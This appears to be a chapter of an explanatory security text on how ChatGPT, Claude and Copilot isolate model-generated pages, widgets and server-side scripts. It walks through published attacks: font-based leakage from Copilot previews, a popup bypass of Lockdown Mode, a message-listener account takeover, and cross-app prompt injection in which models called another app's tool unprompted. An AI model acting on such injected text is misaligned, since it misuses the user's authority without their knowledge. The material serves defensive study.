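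In 2026, researchers published three ways data could leak from such previews, one in Microsoft 365 Copilot and two in ChatGPT. The vendors have fixed all three.

### Four layers around a generated page

Suppose the manager's chat runs at chat.example, and the provider serves the dashboard from another domain, usercontent.example, where nobody has an account. If the dashboard's code tries to read the conversation around it or the chat's stored data, the browser compares the two origins and blocks the attempt. This is the most dependable layer because the browser enforces it whatever the code does.

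The second layer is the iframe's sandbox attribute. Unless the developer grants exceptions, it stops the embedded page from running scripts, submitting forms, opening windows or redirecting the page that contains it. It also gives the embedded page an opaque origin, a temporary identity that matches no other page. The developer then restores the permissions that generated pages need. A dashboard needs scripts and often little else, but the developer has to choose the permissions before knowing what the model will write.

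The third layer is a separate content security policy (CSP) for the generated page. The host page's policy has to suit the whole chat application, so a policy for the dashboard alone can be much stricter about where data may go.

The last layer is the message channel. Browsers let frames on different origins send each other messages, which generated pages often need to do, for example to report their height so that the iframe fits. Mukul Goyal of the security firm Parameter compares the channel to a mail slot, through which a page can deliver a message to a room it cannot enter. The host page should check which frame sent each message, accept only a few kinds of message, and treat the contents as data instead of markup. The browser reports where a message came from but leaves the checking to the receiving code, so this layer depends more than the others on programmers remembering to write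 the checks.

The layers overlap only partly:

| Layer | What it stops | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate origin | Generated code reading the chat, its stored data or the user's session | An opaque origin, if the sandbox setting provides one, still keeps the code out |
| Reduced permissions | Generated code opening windows or moving the main page to another address | The session stays out of reach, but data in the generated page may leave through a new window |
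| Policy inside the iframe | Generated code sending data through pictures, fonts or background connections | The session stays out of reach, but data in the generated page may leave |
| Narrow message channel | Generated code getting the host page to act for it | Only the host page's own defences, because the host page acts with its own privileges |

The failure in the second row can happen with the policy still in place because opening a window takes the user to a page, much as clicking a link does, and a CSP does not limit where links lead. The last row is the most serious because isolating the frame does not help if the host page carries out a harmful request on the frame's behalf.

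### Why some products nest two iframes

Frédéric Barthelet, the technology chief of Alpic, which hosts apps for chat assistants, inspected ChatGPT's page and found each third-party app in an iframe inside another iframe. Claude uses the same arrangement. His article *Why MCP and ChatGPT Apps Use Double Iframes* (2026) explains it by describing the simpler designs and what goes wrong with each.

The simplest design puts the app's HTML directly into an iframe in the host page. Without a sandbox setting, the browser gives that iframe the host page's origin and CSP. ChatGPT's CSP requires a random value on scripts, as in the strict CSP from the previous section. The app's scripts don't have that value, so the app doesn't work. If OpenAI loosened the CSP, the app would run, but it could also read ChatGPT's stored data and send it to the app's developer.

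Sandboxing the iframe solves this by giving the app an opaque origin. But browsers file stored data by origin, so the app loses its storage and can't, for instance, keep a user's settings between visits. The developer can let the iframe keep its real origin, but in this design that is the host page's origin, and a page with that origin and permission to run scripts can remove its own sandbox.

The app could instead load from its developer's server, which has its own origin. OpenAI would then have to list every developer's domain in ChatGPT's policy and update the list for each new app. The chat provider could also serve all the apps from one domain it controls. This needs only one entry in the policy, but the provider has to run a service that delivers other companies' code, which a small chat company may not be able to afford.

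The double iframe avoids most of these problems. The outer iframe loads a small page, the loader, from the provider's content domain. The loader is the same for every app, so running it takes few resources. The host page sends the app's HTML to the loader, which puts it into the inner iframe. The app shares the loader's origin, which is different from the chat's. Each app gets its own subdomain, so one app cannot read what another has stored. Cookies need extra care, because a cookie can apply to several subdomains.

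The loader also carries a policy for the app, which the provider builds from a list of domains its developer declares. The host page can therefore keep its strict policy while the app has a different one. If the developer leaves a domain out, the browser blocks it and part of the app fails. Barthelet reports that ChatGPT's developer mode used to skip this check, so some developers discovered missing domains only when OpenAI rejected their app or it failed for users.

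The inner and outer iframes in this design share an origin, so code in the app has to escape only once. The second iframe mainly gives the app a stable origin and its own policy. An attacker who found a fault in the loader's permissions or the host page's message handling would gain as much as with one iframe.

### Claude's artifacts, as designed and as measured

In 2024, soon after Anthropic built its sandbox for Artifacts, the writer Gergely Orosz interviewed five of the company's engineers about it. Willison summarises the interview in *How Anthropic built Artifacts*. A small team built the feature in three months, starting from a prototype in Streamlit, a tool for making simple data apps. The hardest part was building a robust sandbox for model-written code.

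The engineers settled on sandboxed iframes with "full-site process isolation", meaning the browser runs the artifact's site and claude.ai in separate processes on the user's computer. This helps if the browser has a fault, because code in one process cannot directly read the other's memory. They wanted above all to protect the user's main session from a malicious artifact. They also added strict content security policies to control network access.

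Two years later, Pluto Security tested the sandbox from outside in the August 2026 study that included the planted credentials. It found that each web artifact has its own origin, a subdomain with a long random name on a domain that Anthropic keeps for user content. Artifacts cannot read each other or claude.ai.

The policy that Pluto recorded restricts an artifact's connections more tightly than its scripts. An artifact may run any script written into the page, including code that creates more code as it runs. It may connect and submit forms only to its own origin. The browser also blocks its access to the camera, the microphone and the user's location. This is sensible because the browser can reliably block a connection, but neither it nor Anthropic can reliably tell a harmful script from a useful one.

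Pluto's researchers tested the policy by publishing an artifact that tried to reach a server they controlled in five ways. Two were the standard methods scripts use to request data. The others were a continuous two-way connection, an image, and a browser feature for sending short reports in the background. The browser blocked all five, and the server recorded nothing.

The five blocked channels include the most common ones, and the result agrees with both the recorded policy and the engineers' 2024 account. This makes it stronger evidence than most vendors' descriptions of their own sandboxes, but it doesn't prove that no other channel exists.

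Artifacts that show live data from a user's accounts need the message channel, which Pluto also tested. The viewer must first enable each connected account for that page. The host page then makes every request, using the viewer's session. The artifact's code only passes messages and never holds a key to the account, so an attacker who controlled that code could not steal one. Users cannot make artifacts with connected accounts public.

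Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office tasks, instead saves an artifact on the user's computer and displays it in an isolated part of the desktop app. The page reaches Anthropic's servers only when the user shares it, which helps privacy while the user is still working on it.

Because of this strictness, the manager's dashboard could not show product photos from the supplier's site or load a charting library from an outside server, so the model has to include the images and code the dashboard needs in the page itself.

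### Copilot's preview and its borrowed policy

An earlier section described how the HTML preview in Microsoft 365 Copilot removed image tags but left style rules that could fetch files (CVE-2026-24299). The preview also had no dependable content security policy (CSP) of its own. Stopping the leak at the network depended on the assumption that the product around Copilot would have a CSP strict enough to block whatever the sanitiser missed.

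Johann Rehberger, who found the flaw, examined the differing policies of several products that contained Copilot. According to Embrace The Red, the lists of permitted image sources were long and included domains where Microsoft's customers can publish their own content and others for test versions of Microsoft's services. Some entries contained what looked like employees' usernames, so individual staff may have added domains for their own work. Rehberger concluded that nobody was controlling the lists tightly.

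Rehberger had planned to map the policies product by product, but this turned out to be unnecessary. The rules for fonts were even looser than the rules for images, and desktop Word and the online versions of Word and Excel all had the same weakness, even though the details of their policies differed.

Microsoft took much longer to deal with this flaw than OpenAI later took with the account takeover described below. It confirmed on 12 November 2025 that it could reproduce the problem, awarded a bounty on 17 December, began releasing the fix on 25 February 2026 and finished 140 days after Rehberger's first report. The number of products involved may explain part of the delay. Rehberger notes that more than 80 Microsoft products have "Copilot" in their names, though the flaw did not affect all of them.

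Rehberger concludes that when a company embeds an assistant in other software, the makers of the assistant and the surrounding product need to agree on who prevents data from leaving. An assistant that relies on the surrounding page's policy becomes less safe when it moves to a page with a weaker one, even if its code stays the same. If its previews ran in their own iframe with a fixed policy, as Claude's artifacts do, the restrictions would be the same in Word and Excel.

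Rehberger also recommended a check that does not depend on the CSP, like OpenAI's Safe Url system, and did not think Copilot had adopted one yet.

### What Lockdown Mode promises

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations on 13 February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts on 4 June. The optional setting is for people who handle sensitive information and are willing to give up some features to reduce the risk of data theft through prompt injection. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) gives executives and security teams at prominent organisations as examples, and states that most users do not need it.

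ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode "deterministically disables" features that an attacker could use to get data out. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT then reads only stored copies of web pages and may not display images in its answers. It cannot download files for analysis, do longer research tasks or operate a browser as an agent. Users also cannot let code in canvas contact the network.

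In Lockdown Mode, users can still upload files and share conversations, and the setting does not affect network access in Codex. An attacker's instructions can still reach the model through an uploaded file and make its answer wrong. Lockdown Mode is meant to block the last step of data theft, when the data leaves. OpenAI does not guarantee that it will, and the help page now lists "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" among the remaining risks.

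This is a good design for its purpose. When the setting reached personal accounts, Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, wrote that it "looks really good to me". But the setting is meant to close every way out of a conversation, and the HTML preview still had one open.

### New windows that left the sandbox

In February 2026, ChatGPT gained an HTML preview for code blocks and OpenAI announced a setting called Lockdown Mode. Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point Research, a security company's research arm, later found that the preview could bypass Lockdown Mode. Duggan (2026) describes the finding in detail in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*.

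The preview ran in two nested sandboxed iframes. When a page in the preview tried to fetch something from outside, ChatGPT intercepted the request and asked the user to approve it. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* explains that new windows did not go through the same control. The iframe's permissions allowed the page to open new windows, and allowed those windows to open without the sandbox's restrictions. Developers sometimes grant this second permission because, without it, an ordinary website opened from a link in a sandboxed page can fail to work properly.

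To keep generated pages from opening windows freely, OpenAI replaced the browser's window-opening function in ChatGPT with a version that asked the user first. But the replacement applied only to the preview's own page, and a frame nested inside it still had the original function. A window opened from that frame needed no approval, and Lockdown Mode did not restrict it.

The check that failed was therefore JavaScript code enforcing a restriction that the browser could have enforced itself. The browser enforces sandbox permissions on the whole iframe, including any frames inside it. The replacement function was ordinary code in the same environment as the untrusted page, and it covered only the case its programmers had thought of.

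In a web browser, the user normally has to click before a page can open a window. In ChatGPT Classic, the older desktop app built with Electron (a toolkit for making desktop programs from web pages), a window could open without a click. According to Duggan, a malicious custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone has set up with their own instructions, could therefore send out the whole conversation while the user simply chatted with it. Such a leak could do the most harm to people who had turned on Lockdown Mode because their conversations were sensitive.

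The desktop app also made deception easier. The new window kept the ChatGPT icon, and the attacker could choose its title, so a fake update notice or sign-in form would look like part of the program. Check Point showed that an attacker could sign the user out in the main window and then display a fake login page.

The browser was worse in one way, because it could start a download automatically, while the desktop app waited for the user to click. Opening a malicious shared chat in a browser put even people without a ChatGPT account at risk.

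OpenAI told Check Point on 18 September 2026 that it had removed both permissions from the outer iframe. Check Point retested and confirmed that the method no longer worked. TechRadar reports that OpenAI made the change on its servers, and according to Duggan users had nothing to install. The fix is better than a more thorough replacement function would have been, because the browser now blocks the new window no matter which frame tries to open it. However, a generated page can no longer open a second window for a harmless purpose either, such as showing a printable report.

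Check Point published the finding on 5 November, and its report describes no attacks on real users. Duggan found no catalogue number for the flaw, and Check Point does not say how long the permissions had been in place. The preview dates from February, so the flaw was open for about seven months at most.

The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) quotes Eli Smadja, Check Point's head of research, whose broader conclusion for companies is that a security setting for an AI product is only as strong as the application around it. This case fits that conclusion well, since a generated page running its code as written was enough and the model did not have to be the weak point.

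### A shared link that reached the viewer's account

On 13 October 2026, less than a month after that fix, researchers at Parameter Labs found another problem involving the same preview. This one was more serious because it gave an attacker access to the account of someone who opened a shared conversation. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two are different vulnerabilities in the same component.

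*Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) reports that the preview ran in a restricted iframe on a different web address. This design kept the preview's code from reading the signed-in ChatGPT page around it, as intended. The researchers began by asking what the code could still communicate with.

ChatGPT had meanwhile begun to show interactive graphs in conversations, which it drew by loading a mathematics library into the host page. Once loaded, the library listened for messages about its on-screen keyboard for typing formulas, even if the user never opened the keyboard.

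The listener did not check which frame had sent a message, so it accepted messages from the untrusted preview as well as from ChatGPT's own code. It also allowed messages to include HTML, which the library then put into the host page. Goyal at first took one function in the library for a sanitiser, but it only marked the HTML as trusted and passed it on unchanged. The previous section noted the same gap in Trusted Types, where the browser accepts whatever an approved function returns.

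The HTML could not run a script directly, but it could create another iframe. The host page created this one without a sandbox, so the browser gave it the identity of chatgpt.com. ChatGPT's policy still blocked scripts written into the page, but it allowed scripts from a few outside domains, and the researchers got one of those domains to supply their code. EchoLeak had also used a trusted domain, but to send data out.

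According to Goyal, that code could do essentially anything on ChatGPT that the viewer could. In tests between separate accounts, the researchers listed the viewer's recent conversations, opened one that the viewer had never shared, and sent a small part of it to their own server. The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) notes that Parameter reports no use of the flaw against real people.

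The first working version of the attack required the victim to use an app that the researchers controlled, which few people would do. The final version was more dangerous because it needed only an ordinary ChatGPT share link. In its most reliable form, the victim opened the link and clicked the Preview button once. In another form, the preview opened by itself. Anyone who checked the address would have seen the real chatgpt.com.

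OpenAI fixed the flaw quickly. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT*, gives this timeline:

| Date in October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 | Parameter Labs finds the weakness in the code that ChatGPT's users receive |
| 18 | Parameter Labs reports it through OpenAI's bounty programme |
| 21 | OpenAI reproduces it and raises its severity from P2 to P1, the highest level |
| 22–23 | OpenAI fixes one of its two web versions and tightens the CSP |
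| 26 | OpenAI fixes the other version, closes the report and pays $5,000 |
| 28 | Parameter Labs publishes its account |

The whole repair took eight days. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, calls the bounty "a bit cheap for a vulnerability this serious". The criticism is fair, since OpenAI put the flaw in its top category.

The accounts differ about the cause. Cornelißen lists three weaknesses: the listener that did not check its senders, the iframe without a sandbox, and the overly permissive CSP. The Hacker News, following Parameter, leaves the CSP off its list and treats the permitted domain as a last workaround. A stricter CSP would probably have prevented the takeover as the researchers carried it out, but the preview could still have put an attacker's HTML on the real ChatGPT page, where it might have displayed a false message. Checking the sender stops the attack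 before anything untrusted enters the host page. OpenAI made both changes, and by 26 October both web versions rejected the messages on which the attack depended.

### Whether the separation of origins failed

In both ChatGPT cases, the browser correctly kept the preview separate from the host page. The Hacker News writes of the preview in the Parameter case, "That sandbox held." The published accounts of Check Point's finding also don't describe any generated page reading ChatGPT's cookies or stored data. The conversation could leak because the model had put it into the generated page, and the new window then sent it out.

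The features around the separation failed. Check Point got past code that OpenAI had written to take back a permission it had granted. Parameter got a trusted part of the host page to do what the preview could not. This second failure was worse for users because the attacker's code gained the identity of chatgpt.com, so the effect on them was much the same as if the browser's rule had broken, although it had not.

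Whether the preview had a separate origin matters less for Copilot. Rehberger's attack did not need to read the surrounding Word or Excel page, because Copilot had already fetched the email and written its contents into the preview. Even with a fully separate origin, the browser could still have requested the font. The preview lacked a strict limit on connections that applied in every product.

A provider that already uses a separate origin would therefore gain little from stricter separation, at least against these three attacks. It would gain more by granting fewer permissions and giving every preview its own strict policy. It should also check which actions the host page will take when it receives a message. Three cases are too few to show how often each layer fails, and researchers tend to publish attacks that succeed. Pluto's study is an exception, since its researchers attacked the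 artifact sandbox and reported that the sandbox worked.

The message channel is likely to be the hardest of these to keep safe. OpenAI could remove the permission to open windows once, for every preview, but it has to check senders in each listener separately. Cornelißen points out that this includes listeners that come with outside libraries, as the one in ChatGPT did. A programmer who adds a graph feature may not know that the library also listens for messages about a keyboard, and a reviewer who tests the graph would have no reason to look for that. Drawing the graph in its own sandboxed iframe would have kept the library out of the host page, though it would have taken some extra work to fit the graph into the conversation.

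## Widgets that can message the model and call tools

When someone picks a table in a restaurant's booking panel, they expect the assistant to know which table they picked and the Book button to book it. A panel in a sealed frame can't tell the assistant about the choice or make the booking, so it needs a message channel to the chat application. The ChatGPT account takeover that Parameter Labs demonstrated (see the previous section) depended on code that did not check who had sent a message. But even a channel that performs every check lets another company's code act through the chat and put text in front of the model.

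The shop manager's dashboard could do harm mainly by showing something false or sending data out. A widget can also ask the chat application to run a tool, a function on the app's server, such as one that makes a booking. It can post a message to the conversation and change what the model reads before its next reply. A sandbox does not prevent these actions, because the channel between the widget and the chat application is designed to allow them.

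### Booking a table through a panel

The shared standard for such widgets, MCP Apps, extends the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools and data. MCP Apps grew out of OpenAI's system for ChatGPT apps and a community project, MCP-UI. As of 26 January 2026, Claude supported MCP Apps on the web and desktop, and ChatGPT support was due that week (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

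Suppose the shop manager wants to take three colleagues to dinner and has connected a restaurant app. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* describes the steps such an app goes through. When the manager connected it, the chat application received a list of the app's tools and, for any tool with a panel, the location of the panel's template, an HTML page with no booking data yet.

The manager asks for a table for four on Friday. The model chooses the app's search tool and fills in the day and party size. The chat application sends the request to the restaurant company's server and loads the template in a sandboxed iframe. The panel signals that it is ready and receives the manager's language, colour theme and available space. The chat application sends the search details and results to the panel only after this exchange.

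The server can split those results between the model and the panel. The model might get one sentence saying that three tables are free, while the panel also gets the data it needs to draw a floor plan. This keeps the conversation short, but the manager then sees a floor plan when the model has only the sentence.

When the manager taps the table by the window, the panel updates the model's context, the text the model will receive with the manager's next message. If the manager then types "is that one quiet?", the model can use this context to identify the table. Each update replaces the panel's previous one.

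When the manager presses Book, the panel sends the chat application a request to call the booking tool. The chat application passes the request to the restaurant company's server and returns the confirmation to the panel. The model does not have to take part. A developer can hide a tool from the model and reserve it for the panel, which suits a button that only loads more results. The panel might also post a message to the model requesting directions to the restaurant, and the model would reply as usual.

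The manager has less chance to see some of these steps than others:

| What the panel does | What happens next | What the standard provides for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a tool call | The app's server acts, for example by booking the table | The chat application may ask for approval first |
| Posts a message | The message joins the conversation and the model replies | The chat application may ask for consent |
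| Updates the model's context | The model reads the update at its next turn | The chat application may show the update |

A posted message enters the conversation in the user's role, so the model may treat it much as if the manager had typed it. Context updates are even harder to notice. The launch announcement lists the ability of apps to "quietly update the model's context for later" as an advantage. When a widget only passes on a choice of table, this is harmless and saves the manager some typing. Unnoticed input matters more when the same model can also use the manager's email, calendar and other apps.

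### What the standard requires and what it leaves open

Salomon, Yosef and colleagues (2025), in *SEP-1865*, set out the full rules for chat applications, which they call hosts. They proposed the standard in November 2025, and its stable version has the same date as the January launch. As in most technical standards, a host has to follow rules marked "must", needs a good reason to skip those marked "should", and is free to ignore those marked "may".

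A host must put every widget in a sandboxed iframe. A host that runs as a web page must also load the widget through a separate origin, using the double iframe that Barthelet found in ChatGPT and Claude.

The host must also restrict the widget's network access. The developer declares the domains that the widget needs, and the host turns the list into a CSP. If the developer declares none, the widget cannot load outside images or scripts or contact any outside server. The host may block domains on the list but must not allow any that are missing from it. Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS* tells developers to declare even a server on their own computer during testing.

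These lists are coarser than the sales dashboard's policy in an earlier section, where the developer could allow pictures from a supplier's domain and still block scripts from it. MCP Apps has a single list for pictures, scripts, styles, fonts and media, so a developer who declares a domain for its photos also lets the widget run code from it. Because the developer writes the list, it protects better against an outsider who tampers with an honest developer's app than against a dishonest developer. A dishonest developer hardly needs an extra domain, since whatever the widget includes in a tool call already goes to the app's own server.

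Developers must declare templates in advance, partly for security reasons. In MCP-UI, a tool could return a new page with each result. Salomon and colleagues required fixed templates instead, so that hosts could load them faster and review them before use. They postponed support for widgets that display a live outside website, partly because those would be hard for hosts to review.

They then say that a host can check the template for obviously malicious patterns, warn the user, and keep a fingerprint of each template so that it can recognise and block a bad one. They do not use the word "must" for any of these steps. A fingerprint would show that the panel's code had changed since the review, but it would not cover the text that the server later sends to the panel, because that text is not part of the template.

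Messages between widget and host follow a fixed format, which makes them easy to record. The specification recommends, but again does not require, that hosts check incoming messages and log the tool calls that widgets make. A log can help an investigator work out what an app did, but only after an action such as booking a table has happened.

The most important choice the standard leaves to the host is whether to ask the user before passing on a widget's tool call. This freedom makes sense because users would not want to approve every press of a refresh button. But the standard firmly limits a widget to tools on its own app's server, and the host must refuse a call to any tool the developer has reserved for the model. The restaurant panel therefore can't use the manager's calendar app directly.

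The working group that maintains MCP Apps plans to test hosts' sandboxing, permissions and content security policies, and whether they keep messages auditable, according to its charter, published by Model Context Protocol. A host that never asked for consent could presumably pass, since the standard does not require it to ask.

### OpenAI's additional rules

OpenAI uses the same standard for ChatGPT and adds its own rules. Its *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) explains these rules to companies, while *Security & Privacy* tells developers how to apply them and advises assuming that prompt injection will reach their servers.

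| Subject | Compulsory under MCP Apps | Recommended or optional under MCP Apps | OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A sandboxed iframe for every widget | Access to the camera, microphone, location or clipboard if the developer requests it | OpenAI's own sandbox, with no access to the clipboard or browser dialogs |
| Network | Block undeclared domains | Warn users about outside connections | Only the app's declared servers, unless OpenAI reviews and approves more |
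| Other pages inside the widget | Block them unless declared | – | Off by default; the developer must justify them |
| Messages to the model | – | Log them, ask for consent or show them | OpenAI monitors them and treats them as untrusted, but need not show them |
| Tool calls | Refuse a widget's call to a tool reserved for the model | Ask for approval | The user confirms consequential actions |

OpenAI's rules are stricter than the standard in most rows. Under the exception for other pages, a page embedded in the widget follows its own CSP, so the widget's list of domains does not limit what that page may contact. A reviewer therefore has to examine the embedded page as well.

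OpenAI's whitepaper calls a widget's hidden message to the model a "whisper". Whispers should contain only what the model needs to follow the user's progress, such as a chosen filter or a finished step. They cannot fetch more data or carry out actions themselves. OpenAI can immediately switch off an app that turns out to be malicious.

The rules on confirmation are less clear. According to the whitepaper, actions that change something are designed to always require the user's explicit confirmation. But OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* records that in June 2026, the month of the whitepaper, users became able to choose whether connected apps ask for permission every time, before making changes, or only before important changes. A manager who picked the last option might get no prompt for a dinner booking, depending on what ChatGPT counts as important.

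ChatGPT also relies on developers to label their tools. OpenAI's *Reference* requires labels stating whether each tool only reads information, whether it can delete or overwrite data, and whether it reaches the open internet. These labels only influence how ChatGPT presents a call to the user, so the app's server still has to check that the user is allowed to take the action. OpenAI's rule for the data itself is more dependable. If a call needs approval, ChatGPT does not give the widget the details the model filled in until the user approves.

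ChatGPT and the standard differ on whether the model receives the structured data in a tool's result. Salomon and colleagues describe this data as material for drawing the panel and say it is not passed to the model. In ChatGPT, both the panel and the model receive it. A developer building a restaurant widget to the standard might include other diners' names in that data for the floor plan and unintentionally expose them to the model. The names would belong in another part of the result, which neither system passes to the model.

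### How one app can influence another

None of these rules separates the text one app gives the model from the text another app gives it. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) examines what can go wrong when several apps share a conversation. Some of the problems it describes were still unresolved at publication, so this account stays general.

They first measured how widely people might be exposed. OpenAI's directory grew from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888 by 4 May 2026, with 369 added in March. The researchers collected the widget code that any user would receive on connecting to an app. Their main analysis covers 806 code bundles, although a table gives the number as 969 out of 1,301 widgets. They found that 75 of the 888 apps (8.4%) could post messages to the conversation. The examples they checked by hand were harmless. For instance, a language-learning app asked the model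 for a practice sentence after a vocabulary quiz.

The researchers built two apps, one that suggested sights and one that found hotels. A user asked the first app about Tokyo and got a proper answer, but the app also left misleading text in the conversation. When the user later asked for hotels, the model used the second app to search in Osaka. In another version, the model called the hotel app straight away, without a request from the user.

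The model here is what computer scientists call a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority by someone who lacks that authority. The sightseeing app could not call the hotel app's tool itself, but the model could, and it did so because it receives the user's words and every app's contributions as one text, with no dependable record of who wrote what. The hotel app worked correctly, but a user who booked a room in the wrong city would probably blame it or assume the model had made a mistake.

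The researchers tested six ChatGPT models (GPT o3, two variants of GPT 5.2, and one each of GPT 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5), and all were vulnerable to both versions. The paper records only success or failure after an unstated number of sessions with each model, so it does not show success rates or whether newer models are less vulnerable. There is a little evidence that training helps. GPT 5.5 Thinking ignored every misleading instruction that the researchers put into one kind of tool result, although it followed those that arrived by other routes.

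ChatGPT also accepted undocumented settings that made the influence stronger and harder for the user to notice. The researchers found no outside developer using them, which suggests nobody was exploiting this part of the weakness through published widget code, but they could not see what the apps' servers were doing.

The experiment also leaves some doubt about how much damage such an app could do in practice. The hotel app could only search, so the researchers did not test whether users would notice the wrong city when ChatGPT asked them to confirm a booking. They also never submitted the malicious app to OpenAI for review.

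### Why review before publication is not enough

Developers have to submit an app for review before OpenAI lists it (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*). The submission guidelines in OpenAI's *Apps SDK* forbid tool descriptions that steer the model away from other apps. A reviewer can enforce that rule by reading the descriptions.

Messages to the model are harder to review. Wang and colleagues found 198 places where widgets post them, and in "a non-trivial fraction" the widget builds the text while it runs, often from material on the developer's server. A reviewer could read every line of the language-learning app's code in March and still not know what messages it would send the model in May. The developer might change the server's text for good reasons, such as adding a lesson, but a harmful change would use the same code.

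Review can still catch careless or obviously dishonest developers, and OpenAI can remove an app that misbehaves later. But OpenAI does not vet the custom apps that companies add to ChatGPT themselves. It recommends that these companies connect only to servers they know and trust.

### OpenAI's response

Wang and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the report and later ruled it out of scope for its bounty programme, which at the time classed this kind of prompt injection as a model behaviour issue. The undocumented settings still worked in May, and OpenAI's changelog has no entry about them through August.

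The June whitepaper does not mention the study, but its account of whispers partly answers it. OpenAI argues that a whisper gives an app no new access and that the model must still make any tool call within the user's existing permissions. This does limit a malicious app that works alone, but it does not address the hotel search, because the user had already allowed the model to use the hotel app. The remaining protection is for the model to treat the whisper as untrusted, which all six models failed to do in May.

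ChatGPT's behaviour may have changed since then. In June, a developer complained on OpenAI's community forum that previously hidden widget messages had begun to appear in full in the web version of ChatGPT, though they stayed hidden in the mobile apps. By late August, another developer reported in the post *Bug* that such messages were visible but no longer led the model to call tools, although the same words did when a person typed them. Both changes would make it harder for one app to influence another unnoticed. But the developers considered them faults, and neither post includes a reply from OpenAI saying whether they were intentional.

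The first complaint also shows why developers want hidden messages. That developer's widget displayed a row of cards, and when a user chose one, the model needed a long description of it. ChatGPT had a separate way to supply such background, but the developer said it accepted the text and then lost it. So the developer put the whole description into a message, which users could now see. Users need to see what an app tells the model to be able to check it, but few would want to read all of it.

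### Keeping apps apart

Wang and colleagues recommend that OpenAI first remove the undocumented settings, which no documented feature needs. They also want ChatGPT to display every message from an app with the app's name beside it. They suggest that ChatGPT ask the user before the model calls one app's tool just after a different app has added text to the conversation. This last measure would have caught the hotel search only if the prompt showed the city and the user read it. People who see many prompts also learn to click through them, which is OpenAI's own worry about link warnings.

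They reject the simplest remedy, stopping widgets from posting any messages. That would break the language-learning app and others like it, and apps would still supply text to the model through tool results.

In the long run, they want the model's context to separate apps much as Android does. Android gives each app its own identity and storage, and checks for permission when one app asks another for data. In a chat, each app would get a separate context containing only a summary of what it needs, such as the city and dates for a hotel search. Every piece of text would have a recorded author, and apps would start with no access to one another. This would probably require changes to both ChatGPT and how OpenAI trains its models.

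Strict separation would also inconvenience users, because combining apps would be slower or require more approvals. People connect several apps because the model can use them together, for example by finding a flight with one and adding it to their calendar with another.

Separation also has a weak point where an app's answer returns to the main conversation. A phone's operating system can deliver a message between apps without acting on its contents, but a model has to read a paragraph to judge whether it is safe, and reading it may change what the model does next. Wang and colleagues therefore call the remaining risk "irreducible by any known technique".

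That conclusion is convincing for free text but too pessimistic for some of the other data apps return. Ordinary code can check that a price is a number or that a date falls on a Friday, and such values have little room for hidden instructions. The researchers suggest that apps could declare what each result is for, so that ChatGPT could reject anything else. A hotel app would have to leave out some details about its rooms to fit a strict format, much as declarative interfaces limit design choices.

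### Connected accounts in Claude's artifacts

Claude's artifacts can also use a person's connected accounts, but they involve the model less. For example, a team leader might publish a dashboard that shows upcoming meetings and has a button for filing a task. A colleague who opens it must enable each account for that page, and the dashboard's requests then use the colleague's own access.

Pluto Security tested whether a viewer could reach the author's data this way and found that the protection held at every layer its researchers could examine. The requests they recorded contained nothing that identified the author, so a server could not confuse the two people. Pluto concludes that the design prevents confused-deputy attacks, which is well supported for the case it tested, where one person might use another's access.

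The hotel search in the ChatGPT experiment ran with the right user's permission, but it went wrong because the sightseeing app had influenced the model. An artifact's requests largely avoid this problem because the host page makes them when the artifact's code triggers them, without a model choosing a tool at that moment. However, Claude also supports MCP Apps, whose widgets can send text to a model that has other tools. Wang and colleagues expect similar weaknesses wherever apps share a model's context, but they tested only ChatGPT.

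When colleagues consent to each page, they learn which accounts the dashboard will use, but not what its code will do with them. Reading a calendar is fairly safe, because the artifact's network rules stop the page from sending the entries to an outside server. Filing a task, however, makes a change in the colleague's name, and Pluto does not report whether Claude asks again before each such change.

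## Scripts that run on the provider's servers

When the shop manager needs an answer rather than a dashboard, such as which branch lost the most sales last quarter, an assistant can write a short program, run it on its provider's computers, and reply with a sentence and a chart. The program never runs in the manager's browser, so the browser's rules about origins, frames and connections do not apply to it. The provider's own network rules have to limit its connections instead, and researchers have repeatedly found gaps in those rules.

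### From a spreadsheet to an answer

The provider copies the manager's spreadsheet into a container, a closed-off part of a server with its own files and programs. The model writes a script, usually in Python, and software in the container runs it and returns the output to the model. If the script fails because a column has an unexpected name, the model reads the error message, corrects the script and tries again. The model then writes its reply and attaches any chart or file the script produced.

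Willison (2025) explains in *My review of Claude's new Code Interpreter* that Claude's October 2024 analysis tool ran JavaScript in the user's browser. In September 2025, Anthropic added a tool that runs Python and other code in a server container, much as ChatGPT had done since 2023.

In Willison's tests, Claude listed its work as short phrases that expanded to show the commands and their output. A manager who doesn't expand them sees only the chart, which would look just as finished if the script had skipped every row without a branch name.

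| | Page in the browser | Script in a container |
|---|---|---|
| Where the code runs | The user's computer | The provider's server |
| What the user sees | The page | A result, and the code only if the user opens it |
| What restricts its connections | The browser, following a content security policy | The provider's network rules |
| Who can inspect those restrictions | Anyone who opens the browser's developer tools | The provider, or someone testing from inside the container |

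### Cutting off the network

The simplest defence is to give the container no outside connection. A script that follows an attacker's instructions can still read the spreadsheet, but it should be unable to send the data anywhere. However, scripts can then use only the packages (ready-made pieces of code) that the provider has already installed.

An allowlist is the usual compromise. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* describes four network settings for organisations: no access, approved package sources only, package sources plus domains that the organisation names, and almost the whole internet. Network access is on by default for personal plans and off for Enterprise plans. For Team plans, the page lists the default as on in one place and off in another, so an owner would need to check the actual setting. When Willison had Claude try three ordinary websites from the container,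 all three requests were blocked, but installing a package worked.

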